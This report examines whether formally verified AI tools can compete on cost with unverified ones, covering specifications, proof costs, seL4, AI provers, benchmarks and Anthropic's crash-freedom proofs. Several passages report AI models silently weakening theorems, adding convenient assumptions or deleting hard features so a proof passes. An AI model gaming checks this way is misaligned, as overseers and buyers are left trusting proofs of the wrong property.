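# Verification costs and whether verified AI tools can compete with unverified ones

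## What a verified AI tool is and what it competes with

Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking each step, that a system meets a specification for every input covered. The specification is an exact mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. Researchers have built tools for such proofs since the 1960s, but for most of that time only specialists used them, on a few compilers, operating-system kernels and theorems. Gavran (2026) recalls in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that people long thought verification was useful only in niche cases, and at worst a complete waste of time. Gavran attributes the recent change in opinion mainly to AI coding. Programmers no longer fully understand the code that AI agents write for them, and AI has also made proofs faster to produce.

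A verified AI tool comes with a machine-checked proof that some stated property holds. This report covers narrow tools, built for a single kind of task such as reading scans or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Their unverified competitors come with tests, trials or no evidence. If a buyer can get an unverified tool sooner and for less money, and it does the same job, the proof has to be worth the extra time and money to somebody. Its worth depends a good deal on what the seller has proved.

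### One small function, tested and proved

Take a function that looks for a value `v` in a list `xs` and returns the position where it found it:

```
find(xs, v):
    i = 0
    while i < length(xs):
        if xs[i] == v: return i
        i = i + 1
    return "not found"
```

Positions start at 0, so a list of three items has positions 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the developer wants a guarantee that the function never reads past the end of the list. The specification is one line: for every list `xs`, every value `v` and every position i that the function reads, 0 ≤ i < length(xs).

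The proof is nearly as short. The counter i starts at 0 and only goes up, so it is never negative. The function reads the list only inside the loop, and it enters the loop only when i < length(xs). Both halves of the condition therefore hold at every read, whatever the length of the list.

Suppose the programmer had typed `<=` in place of `<`. A tester who searches the list [4, 7, 9] for 7 and then 9 gets the correct positions, 1 and 2. The fault appears only when the value is missing from the list and the loop runs on to position 3, which does not exist. Tests that search only for values in the list will miss it. The proof, however, fails because it needs i < length(xs) and the loop now guarantees only i ≤ length(xs), which allows the case that causes the error, i = length(xs). Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that proofs make "for all" claims and tests make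 "there exists" claims. One failed test shows that a bad input exists, but passing tests do not rule out errors on untested inputs.

A person could check the proof for a function this size by eye. Real proofs run to thousands or millions of lines, so people use a proof checker instead. This small program, part of a system such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

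The checker cannot supply the right specification. A version of `find` that always returns "not found" without looking at the list meets the specification above. That one-line property is only a piece of crash freedom, the guarantee that a program never fails with a memory error or failed assertion on the inputs covered. Functional correctness is much stronger. It would require that `find` return a position only if the value is there, and "not found" only if the value is absent. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement the user intended. AI makes this problem worse, because language models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, as *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports from experience. For proofs from an untrusted source, the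 Lean manual recommends a tool that compares the proved statement with one that a person wrote separately, then runs several independently built checkers on the proof. This tool would not catch a mistake in the person's own statement.

A proof's trusted base is everything the proof relies on without proving it, namely the specification, the checker, and a mathematical model of the machine that runs the program. If the proof is about source code, the trusted base also includes the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions. Any of these parts can have bugs, as can the supporting code that a verified program uses when it runs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which a verified version of the compression library zlib relied on. A programmer found the overflow, a memory error closely related to the one in `find`,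 by running the library on many generated inputs.

One way to shrink the trusted base is to prove properties of the compiled program itself. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof of this kind for a complete Linux program, which removes the need to trust the compiler. Keles welcomes the approach but points out that the models of the processor and of Linux still need checking. Keles also wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead use the accurate phrase, "formally verifying X properties of Y".

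### Three products under one name

People apply the phrase "verified AI" to at least three products, and a buyer gets a different guarantee from each.

One kind of verified AI tool is ordinary software that an AI has written, verified or both. The finished program contains no AI model and runs like any other. In a small example from *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle took about an hour to write an algorithm and a machine-checked proof that the algorithm's answers were optimal. The larger cases so far mostly concern code that already existed. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs showed that 239 test entry points would not crash on inputs under 64 megabytes, in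 a modelled processor and Linux environment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. The program they verified was a small test harness for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole of Signal's code library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

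Another kind of product keeps an AI model running and adds an output check, a solver or proof checker that inspects each answer before release. Nobody proves anything about the model itself, which may be wrong most of the time. Users see only the answers that pass, so some of their questions go unanswered. Mathematics is the clearest case. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Aristotle delivered all its solutions as Lean proofs, and in 2026 Anthropic took up Fermat's Last Theorem, also using Lean to check the proof.

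*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) extends the idea to systems that act in the physical world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can audit. The world model becomes part of the trusted base, and its errors accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.001, that lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

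Designers can avoid some of this by proving less at a time. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the scheme, describes a design in which a capable AI controller runs the system and the verifier checks only whether a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety a couple of steps later. If the check fails, the backup takes over. The paper concedes that the scheme does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety, and recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well.

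Lastly, engineers can prove a property of a neural network itself. The usual example is a guarantee that small changes to a picture will not change an image classifier's answer. Write f for the network, x for an image and y for its correct label. The guarantee holds at x if f(x′) = y for every x′ within a distance ε of x. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with such a proof, so it can never exceed ordinary accuracy. A hospital using such a network knows that a little noise will not change the diagnosis on the certified images, but it has no proof that the diagnosis will be right for the next patient.

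### The rival

A verified tool competes with an unverified narrow tool for the same task. "Unverified" means only that the tool has no formal proof, and a good one may have a lot of other evidence that it works. Its makers can write example-based tests, as with `find` above. They can also use property-based testing, in which they state general properties and a computer tests them on thousands of generated inputs. AI has strengthened this method too. Anthropic built an agent that infers properties code should have and then tests them, and it found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most popular Python packages.

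Developers of unverified tools can also benefit from formal methods without finishing a proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had a model translate one of the company's software kits into Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. This improved the software, though nobody had proved it correct.

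Trials and field records give a different sort of evidence, from which statisticians can estimate a failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is slightly generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have about a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. A tester would need roughly three million such miles to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. For many purposes, a million-mile record is still enough to justify a purchase, provided that the roads stay like the test roads.

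Evidence from testing is worth much less when somebody is trying to make the tool fail. Attackers choose inputs that the testers missed, so failure rates in ordinary use don't predict how often attacks will succeed. Dalrymple and colleagues point to ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before release, and whose safety precautions users got round within a day. Proofs have their clearest advantage in this setting. Where the buyer mainly cares whether a diagnosis is right, a large clinical trial answers the question, while a proof that the tool won't crash is irrelevant to it.

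### The safety tax

A safety tax is the extra cost, delay and lost performance that come with adding a safety measure to a product. For verification, it has five parts: the specification, the proof, the lost performance, the upkeep and the delay.

Somebody who understands the task has to write the specification. For "never read past the end of the list" this takes a minute, but for "diagnose correctly" nobody has managed it. Historically, the proof was the hard part. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that the proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, run to eight times as many lines as the compiler, and that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Tolmach and Klaus think that easier proofs have moved the bottleneck to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions.

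Lost performance is whatever the product gives up to make a proof possible: speed, features, or good answers that a cautious check rejects. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a proposed screen for dangerous DNA. The screen would block any sequence whose proteins could help a virus enter human cells, which would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

The proof needs upkeep from the first change to the product. If a programmer rewrites `find` to search from the end of the list, the old proof no longer applies to the code, even though the specification is the same. Verification also takes time, during which the unverified rival is already on sale.

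Sales growth affects the five parts differently. A seller pays for the specification and the first proof once and can spread that cost over every copy sold. Lost performance affects every user at each use, however many copies are sold. In a large market, a product with an expensive proof and no loss of speed may therefore do well while a product with a free proof and a noticeable loss of speed does badly.

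### Whether the tax is too high

Dalrymple and colleagues believe that their methods could plausibly deliver strong guarantees "while remaining competitive with AI systems without such guarantees". They give no cost figures. Their main argument is that developers can reuse specifications and proof methods, so the cost per system falls over time. They acknowledged in 2024 that guaranteeing even simple software properties took a very large amount of specialised labour, and they expected AI to remove that burden. Their expectation has held up for the proof itself, and by November 2026 Keles judged that AI had made formal verification mainstream.

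A commercial sceptic can still expect buyers to choose the cheaper unverified tool. Buyers can see price, features and release date on the day of purchase, but the failure that a proof prevents may never happen, or may hurt someone else. AI also makes unverified tools cheaper to build and test, so cheaper proofs alone do not close the cost gap. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, and customers who cannot tell a proof of crash freedom from a proof of functional correctness have little reason to pay extra for either.

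Much of the published criticism of guaranteed safe AI doesn't discuss whether verified tools can compete with unverified ones. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mostly addresses doubts that the guarantees are achievable, for instance because a proof about a model of the world may not hold in the world itself. Those doubts matter less for narrow tools in well-understood settings, where the more serious objection is commercial.

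Whether verified tools can compete matters because some plans for living with powerful AI rely on safe narrow tools. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI hope that many separate applications, in power grids, water supplies, computer hardware and DNA screening, will make it much harder for a hostile person or AI system to do large-scale damage. But a DNA synthesiser with verified screening gives no protection against a customer who sends the order to a cheaper machine without it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* accordingly favours verifying small, widely used codebases with concrete plans for adoption.

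## Decide what has to be proved

A seller must choose which property of a tool to prove, and that choice largely determines what the proof costs and how much it is worth to a buyer. For a tool that reads medical scans, proving that it never crashes costs relatively little but is irrelevant to the diagnosis, and nobody can write "diagnose correctly" as a theorem. The most promising products fall between these extremes, where people have already agreed in writing on what the product should do.

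### From crash freedom to the outside world

Crash freedom is the easiest property to specify because it means much the same thing for every program. Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* points out that developers who don't yet know what a customer wants can still assume the customer doesn't want random crashes or security holes. The specification therefore needs almost no knowledge of the product. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that, for the 123 libraries Anthropic covered, software automatically converted existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs, into specifications.

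Functional correctness is harder because someone has to define the right answer for every input. The work is manageable when experts have already published a standard. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how its engineers translated a cryptographic standard from NIST, the US standards agency, into Lean. They kept the standard's loops and updates so a cryptographer can compare the two texts line by line. The Lean version also runs as a program, so they can test it on inputs with known correct outputs.

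One of the main theorems about the verified zlib library is that decompress(compress(x)) = x for every input x under one gigabyte. Two functions that just copied their input would also satisfy this equation, so a buyer who wants smaller files, or files that other programs can open, needs further theorems about the compressed format.

A property of the outside world is harder still to prove, because the proof needs a world model. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed but no proof that the rover would land safely on Mars.

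The model does not have to be exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends a "sound overapproximation", a model that allows everything that could really happen and possibly some things that could not. A proof that nothing the model allows is harmful therefore covers everything that could really happen. For example, an engineer who knows only that a temperature will stay below 50 can still prove a machine safe if it is safe at every temperature below 50.

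If M is much larger than R, it will include harmful outcomes that never occur in practice, and the verifier will reject good actions because of them. The method also depends on R ⊆ M, a claim about physics or biology that a proof checker can't test, so people have to support it with measurements.

### How people write a specification

Specification work consists mostly of decisions. Tolmach and Klaus take the example of a concurrent queue, which several parts of a program can use at the same time to pass work to each other. Engineers have to decide whether to prove that it never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that no part of the program can block the others. They also have to decide what to assume, such as whether the computer can run out of memory. A prover can start only after they have made these choices.

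*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) shows how this works for real cryptographic code. A tool translates the code from the programming language Rust into Lean, an engineer states the theorem, people or AI systems write the proof, and Lean checks it. For simple functions, the engineers wrote the specification by hand as a plain mathematical function with conditions on its inputs. For others, they imported a definition from a library of formalised cryptography.

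One function in a cryptographic check decides how far to shrink the problem in each round. If h is the current size, t the final size and m the largest step allowed (all on a logarithmic scale), the two theorems about the result r are r ≤ m and r ≤ h − t. An AI prover called Aleph proved both in February 2026. But a function that always returned 0 would also satisfy both theorems, and the check would never make progress. The bounds are necessary for the check to be sound, but proving them is far from proving functional correctness.

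In this project people still designed the specifications, chose the mathematical abstractions and found the loop invariants. A loop invariant is a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop, such as "i is never negative" in `find`. Klaus and colleagues caution that their evidence on the AI provers comes from two theorems and some informal trials. Larger projects have since given AI more of the work. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had an agent write the specifications for Signal under human guidance. About 6.5 million lines of proof depend on some 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model.

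A proof engineer, who writes specifications and proofs for software, can't do this alone, because only the people who own or use the product know what it is for. Even they often haven't decided exactly what it should do. *Specifications Don't Exist*, by Galois, a company that verifies software for clients, describes asking for a specification and getting either two slides or 7,000 pages of loosely structured prose. When the company reports that the system departs from the document, the client may reply that it doesn't matter, or that the team changed that part six months ago. When asked whether the specification should allow some unusual behaviour, clients often say they have never thought about it.

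People who can't read formal logic can still help decide what to prove if they see concrete cases. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs from a request and shows the user inputs for which their outputs differ. If someone requests the elements that two lists share, they may have to say whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A "no" means that they want each shared element once. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study used small benchmark problems, and the method settles only the ambiguities that the candidate programs reveal.

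### Why cheap proofs make specification the bottleneck

A proof checker lets people accept an AI's proof without reading it. Nothing comparable exists for specifications, because they must be judged against what the user wants. Better provers therefore reduce the effort of proving far more than the effort of deciding what to prove. Kleppmann still counts this as progress, since writing a specification takes much less time than writing a proof by hand. The total effort falls, but human judgement makes up a larger share of what remains.

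AI can also draft specifications, but the drafts are much less reliable than the proofs. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean but translated only 60.5% faithfully. In another test, researchers asked Claude for a model of etcd, a widely used data store. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original paper on the protocol etcd uses. The result passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code. Having a second AI model review the drafts helps only partly, since AI reviewers missed a quarter of the bad specifications in a further study.

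Keles adds that when a proof took years, people assumed nobody would spend that long on a trivial property, and other researchers reviewed and built on the result. AI can now produce a proof of almost anything overnight, so a proof is no longer evidence that somebody thought the property was worth proving. A buyer has to read the specification or pay someone else to read it.

The closer a layer of software is to its users, the harder it is to say what would make it correct. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to the car's seat. Engineers can define what an engine should do with a few measurable quantities, and what a database should return for each query. No formula describes a comfortable seat or a pleasant interface, so designers rely on guidelines, taste and users' demands.

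Galois draws a similar line between tasks that are merely expensive and tasks that nobody knows how to begin. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (small operating-system cores), unlike web browsers, have clear boundaries and users who agree on what they should do. The company also spent several years trying to formalise PDF, which has a well-maintained official standard. Many PDF files break that standard, and each PDF reader repairs them in its own way, because users blame the reader when a file won't open. The finished specification matched neither what PDF readers do nor what everyone agrees they should do. So a written standard is a good sign for a seller only if existing products follow it.

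### How a valid proof can mislead

A specification can be so weak that bad programs meet it. Lahiri gives an example, written by a language model and labelled "strong" by expert reviewers, for a program that finds the shared elements of two lists. The specification requires every element of the result to be in both lists and forbids repeats. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The fix is to require that an element be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. An automated test found the gap by altering correct answers and counting how many of the altered answers the specification still accepted.

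A theorem can also be empty because its starting assumption is impossible. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, researchers gave an AI translator the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The translator declared x to be a natural number, but no natural power of 3 equals 5. Anything follows from a false assumption, so the wrong statement became provable.

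Other specifications are sensible but leave out what the user meant. A small function called leftpad adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses several versions proved to output max(n, length of the text) characters, where n is the chosen width. But most users want the text to line up on the screen. A Hebrew letter with accents counts as several characters but takes up one space, so the proved versions add too little padding. Nobody has proved the property that users care about, partly because it depends on fonts and on a Unicode standard whose core text runs to 1,243 pages.

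The trusted base can contain a false assumption. Lean has a shortcut that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which assumes that the code agrees with Lean's mathematical definitions. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits found a case where they disagree. For a one-byte piece of text at an extremely distant position, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) derives a contradiction from this disagreement and uses it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's core checker was not at fault, and a command that lists a proof's assumptions reveals the shortcut. Lean's developers merged a fix for the associated memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

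Bugs in verified systems are usually in the parts that nobody proved. During the tests that exposed the Lean runtime bug, a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes crashed the zlib project's archive reader. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the project had no theorems about that reader. More than 105 million test runs found no memory error in the verified code. Colyer (2017), in *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems*, reports a similar pattern in prototypes that run across several computers. Researchers found no errors in the verified protocols, although such errors are common even in mature unverified systems.

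A more troubling case is libcrux, a cryptographic library from Cryspen. It implements ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. One step expands a compressed number y of d bits by calculating 3329·y / 2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. Rounding correctly requires adding half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) shows that the formal specification added 1,664 instead, which is the right constant for compression. For d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of the standard's 0.

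The program was correct, so a real attempt to prove that it met this specification would have failed and exposed the mistake. But the project's default settings accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, while its documentation listed the module as verified. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen at the time, though anyone can check the arithmetic. A claim of verification is worth little to a buyer unless someone independent reruns the proofs with every check switched on.

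### Can anyone prove that DNA is safe?

One dispute about proving properties of the outside world concerns machines that synthesise DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed requiring such machines to prove formally that the DNA they make is safe for humans. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) replied that this asks for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and a full proof would also have to include quantum chemistry. Hatfield-Dodds thinks a world model doesn't remove the difficulty, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong.

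*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a different theorem, one that doesn't require predicting how ill a person would become. To show that a virus can't infect humans, it would be enough to pair each protein the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. Each comparison involves a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius instead of a whole body. Because this screen would also block some useful sequences, such as the gene therapies mentioned earlier, the proposal is to stock antibodies against each suspicious protein and refuse synthesis only where no antibody would work. The post concedes that this is too hard for present technology.

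The reply shows that a useful theorem need not describe the whole human body. It doesn't remove Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because the proof would still depend on a model of protein binding that never misses a dangerous pair, and biologists would have to establish by experiment that the model is that reliable. Cell entry by viruses is also only one danger, so a gene for a toxin could pass the test.

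A seller could prove something much more modest today. Let L be a list of dangerous sequences that a regulator has approved. The theorem would be that the machine never makes any order that contains a sequence in L. This is ordinary functional correctness, and it needs no biology beyond the list. It would protect against software bugs and cleverly malformed orders, which matter when customers may be hostile. But changing one letter of a listed sequence would defeat an exact match, so a useful screener needs a precise rule for near matches. Experts would have to agree on that rule, and any mistake in it would carry over to the verified machine.

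### Products with a property worth buying

A property is worth paying to prove when it covers the failure the buyer fears and testing can't give similar confidence for less. Both conditions tend to hold where attackers choose the inputs or where one rare error can do serious damage. Somebody must also be able to write the property down. These conditions apply to narrow AI products as follows.

| Product | Property a seller can prove | What the buyer must still trust |
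|---|---|---|
| AI-written cryptography or file-reading code | It never crashes and follows a published standard | The formal version of the standard, and any unproved code around it |
| AI-tuned database engine | It returns the same results as a simple reference version | The reference version and the model of the hardware |
| AI scheduler with an output check | Every schedule it releases obeys the listed constraints | That the list is complete and the schedules are good |
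| AI controller for a power grid | It stays within safe limits in a model of the grid | The model and the sensors |
| DNA order screener | It never releases an order that breaks the screening rule | The list and the rule for near matches |
| AI scan reader | The software doesn't crash, and slight noise doesn't change its answer on certified images | The diagnosis |

The code and the database engine have the strongest case, since their specifications cover most of what a buyer wants from them. The scheduler is promising because its seller can verify a small checking program and leave the AI model unproved. The guarantees for the grid controller and the DNA screener depend on the engineers' model of the grid and the biologists' screening rule, so they are useful only with evidence for that model or rule.

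Verified versions of many popular AI products will be hard to sell, because developers often use machine learning for tasks they can't write down as rules. Wayne asks how one would specify a program that distinguishes parks from birds, and notes that pictures would only give examples of each, not define them. A tumour on a scan is hard to specify for the same reason. Hatfield-Dodds therefore doubts that explicitly written, verified software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. A supporter of provable safety, commenting on Dickson, replies that engineers can design new systems with verification in mind instead of verifying arbitrary ones. That works well for a scheduler or a file reader, but redesigning a scan reader would not produce a definition of a tumour.

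## Price the proof: labour, expertise and computing

Before AI could write proofs, the proof was usually the most expensive part of a verified product, and nearly all of its cost was specialists' time. The usual benchmark is the seL4 operating-system kernel, whose developers published figures for the effort.

### What the seL4 proof cost

A kernel is the part of an operating system that shares out memory and processor time and controls which programs can communicate. By 2009 the developers of seL4, a very small kernel, had proved its functional correctness. They wrote an abstract specification of how the kernel should behave, then proved in Isabelle that the C code never does anything the specification forbids. The specification can leave choices open. If it lets the kernel run any program that is ready, for example, the code is correct whichever ready program it picks. The specification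 allows no crashes or unsafe operations, so the proof rules those out too. The developers assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C and is 200,000 lines long, all written by hand. Kleppmann calculates that this is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of labour for every line of C in the kernel.

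Published figures for the total effort differ because they count different things. The usual figure of 20 person-years covers the proof, including the research and new tools it required. Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, attributes about 11 of those person-years to work specific to seL4. Trustworthy Systems gives 25 person-years for everything, including the design and programming of the kernel. A company that already had the tools and wanted to verify a similar kernel by hand should therefore have budgeted closer to 11 person-years than 20.

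If a proof engineer costs an employer $250,000 a year, including overheads, twenty person-years cost $5 million, or about $670 for each verified line of C. Eleven person-years cost $2.75 million, or about $370 a line. The $250,000 is a round assumption, and the results change in proportion to it.

The seL4 developers described their proof as an order of magnitude cheaper than traditional software certification. That comparison matters to a company that would otherwise pay for certification. Most companies compare a proof with ordinary testing. Kleppmann argues that for most systems, the expected cost of bugs was lower than the cost of proving there were none. A company that lost $200,000 a year to bugs in one component would need 25 years to recover $5 million spent on a proof, even if the proof removed every bug.

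### Scarce experts and unreliable estimates

Even a buyer with $5 million would have had trouble finding people who could write the proof. Kleppmann's estimate, which he calls a wild guess, is that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs, which take PhD-level training. If there were 300 of them and they did nothing else, they could finish about 15 proofs of seL4's size in a year. He adds that industrial engineers rarely use formal methods, even for medical devices and aircraft.

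The price was also hard to predict. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* gives an example from AWS LibCrypto, Amazon's cryptography library. Galois proved one version of the core theorems for a fixed set of key sizes and another for keys of any size. The theorems looked extremely similar, but the general version took nearly as much additional work as the first. Galois attributes this to technical reasons. A common one is that a proof for a fixed size can follow the program through a known number of steps, whereas a proof for every size needs a general argument about what each step preserves.

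Galois also finds that a few tricky lines of code often account for most of the cost, and that engineers can't easily predict which ones. Documenting a proof's limits also takes expert time. For AWS LibCrypto, Galois wrote a page of 30 or 40 caveats explaining what the theorems did and did not cover. Removing one caveat at a client's later request may take months of work.

The benefits of proof also come late. In a typical project, engineers write definitions, then prove supporting facts, and only at the end prove the theorem the client wanted. A client who offers a fixed sum for a few months' work may learn that it would pay only for some definitions. When Galois suggested four times the time and eight times the money, most such clients did not call back. A few tests, by contrast, can find a few bugs on the first day.

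A start-up that sells a narrow tool is badly placed to risk a proof costing more than expected. If it has $3 million and the proof will cost either $2 million or $4 million, it may run out of money with the proof unfinished and nothing to sell. Its unverified competitor can stop testing at any point and still have a product. AI can therefore help verified tools by lowering the average cost of a proof and by letting a company find out quickly whether a proof is feasible.

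### How an AI agent writes a proof

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification vastly cheaper and bring it into mainstream software engineering. An expert still had to guide the AI then, but he expected full automation within a few years. The prediction depends on a loop in which the agent proposes a proof and repairs the errors the checker reports until the checker accepts the proof.

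The function `find` from the start of the report shows how the loop works. Suppose the specification now requires that if `find` returns "not found", then `v` is nowhere in the list. To prove this, the agent has to supply a loop invariant.

| Attempt | Invariant the agent proposes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Rejected: when the loop ends, nothing is known about the items it has passed |
| 2 | `v` is at no position up to and including i | Rejected: before the first pass i is 0, and `v` may be at position 0 |
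| 3 | `v` is at no position before i | Accepted |

The third invariant holds at the start because there are no positions before 0. It still holds after each pass because the function returns as soon as it finds `v`, so the loop continues only if `v` is not at position i. When the loop ends, i equals the length of the list, so `v` is not in the list. Each rejection gave the agent something specific to fix.

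How much of the proof the agent must write depends on the tool. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, automatic solvers handle much of the proof, but users often still have to add annotations such as loop invariants. Because many programmers have never learned the logic these require, researchers writing on Dafny's blog proposed dafny-annotator, a tool in which a language model suggests annotations and a search procedure tries them out. In Lean or Rocq, the agent usually has to write more of the proof, but the trusted base does not have to include a large automatic solver.

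The cost of a proof depends heavily on the checker's feedback. Suppose a proof has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p on each try. If the checker identifies the failed step and the agent retries only that one, it needs about n/p tries. For 100 steps and a 90% success rate, that is about 111 tries. If the agent could learn only whether the whole proof was right, it would need to get all 100 steps right at once, which happens in about one in 38,000 complete proofs (0.9¹⁰⁰).

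Steps in a real proof depend on each other, and a bad definition early on can make every later step harder. Some steps have a success rate of zero, because the model isn't good enough or the statement is false. An agent may spend a lot of money on a false statement before anyone notices. Sometimes it can stop by proving the opposite, which shows that the program has a bug.

In Lean and Rocq, a small core program called the kernel checks the finished proof, so the check doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or skill. The kernel rejects an invented step however persuasive the agent's explanation is. A false proof can pass only if the kernel or something else in the trusted base is faulty.

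An agent can still produce a valid proof of the wrong thing by weakening the specification, adding a convenient assumption or changing the program. If it deletes a feature that makes the proof difficult, for example, the new program may meet its specification while customers continue to use the old one. Developers can prevent this by settling the program, the specification and the permitted assumptions beforehand, and not letting the agent change them.

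### What the 2025 benchmark measured

*Vericoding* means having an AI write a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification. The results below are from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tested leading models of the time on thousands of small tasks in three systems: Dafny, Lean, and Verus (which verifies Rust programs).

| Task | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
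|---|---|---|
| Complete the verification of 782 Dafny programs | 89.2% | 96.8% |
| Write verified programs for 157 problems in Dafny | 76.4% | 87.3% |
| Write verified programs for problems from the same set in Verus | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| Write verified programs for 4,006 problems in Lean | 38.0% | 41.8% |

Success rates varied widely by system and by model. On much the same problems, the best model succeeded more than twice as often in Dafny as in Verus. On the Lean problems, GPT-5 solved 38%, the next best model solved 12.7%, and every other model solved less than 7%. Adding a plain-language description to the formal specification did not raise the share of problems that at least one model solved, which went from 87.3% to 86.6% in Dafny and from 46.8% to 37.8% in Verus.

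These tasks came with a specification, so the scores don't measure the cost of deciding what to prove. The programs were also small and self-contained, whereas an agent in a commercial codebase has to find and use definitions and proofs that other people have written. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) therefore uses a separate benchmark, Dalek Bench, in which models complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing code repository.

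Experts had a similar experience on longer proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code could finish many complex proof steps alone, to the author's great surprise, but still needed an expert as "project manager". By autumn 2026, two much larger projects had shown how far companies could reduce the expert's share of the work.

### Crash freedom for 123 libraries

Anthropic and its partner Theorem published the larger of the two projects, by volume of proof, in October 2026. The team started from existing fuzz tests for popular open-source libraries in Google's OSS-Fuzz project. Each test calls a library at one entry point, and the team turned the test's expected outcome into a theorem that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them.

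Fuzzing could never test all the same cases, since a 64-megabyte file can have more than 10 to the power of 150 million different contents.

The project succeeded for 239 entry points in 123 libraries and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes. Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for it, Keles reports, or more than four million per entry point on average. The whole seL4 proof has 200,000 lines. Part of the difference comes from working on compiled code, where one line of C can become several machine instructions. Lines of proof are also a poor measure of value when an AI writes them, because an AI agent has much less reason to look for a shorter argument than a person who has to type every line.

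The guarantee covers only single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, in a model of Linux and of the RISC-V processor design. It applies only to the chosen entry points, so a customer who calls the library in another way may still hit a bug. Some theorems are about programs that Claude had patched. The patches fixed real bugs, some undetected for years, but the proofs don't cover the original versions.

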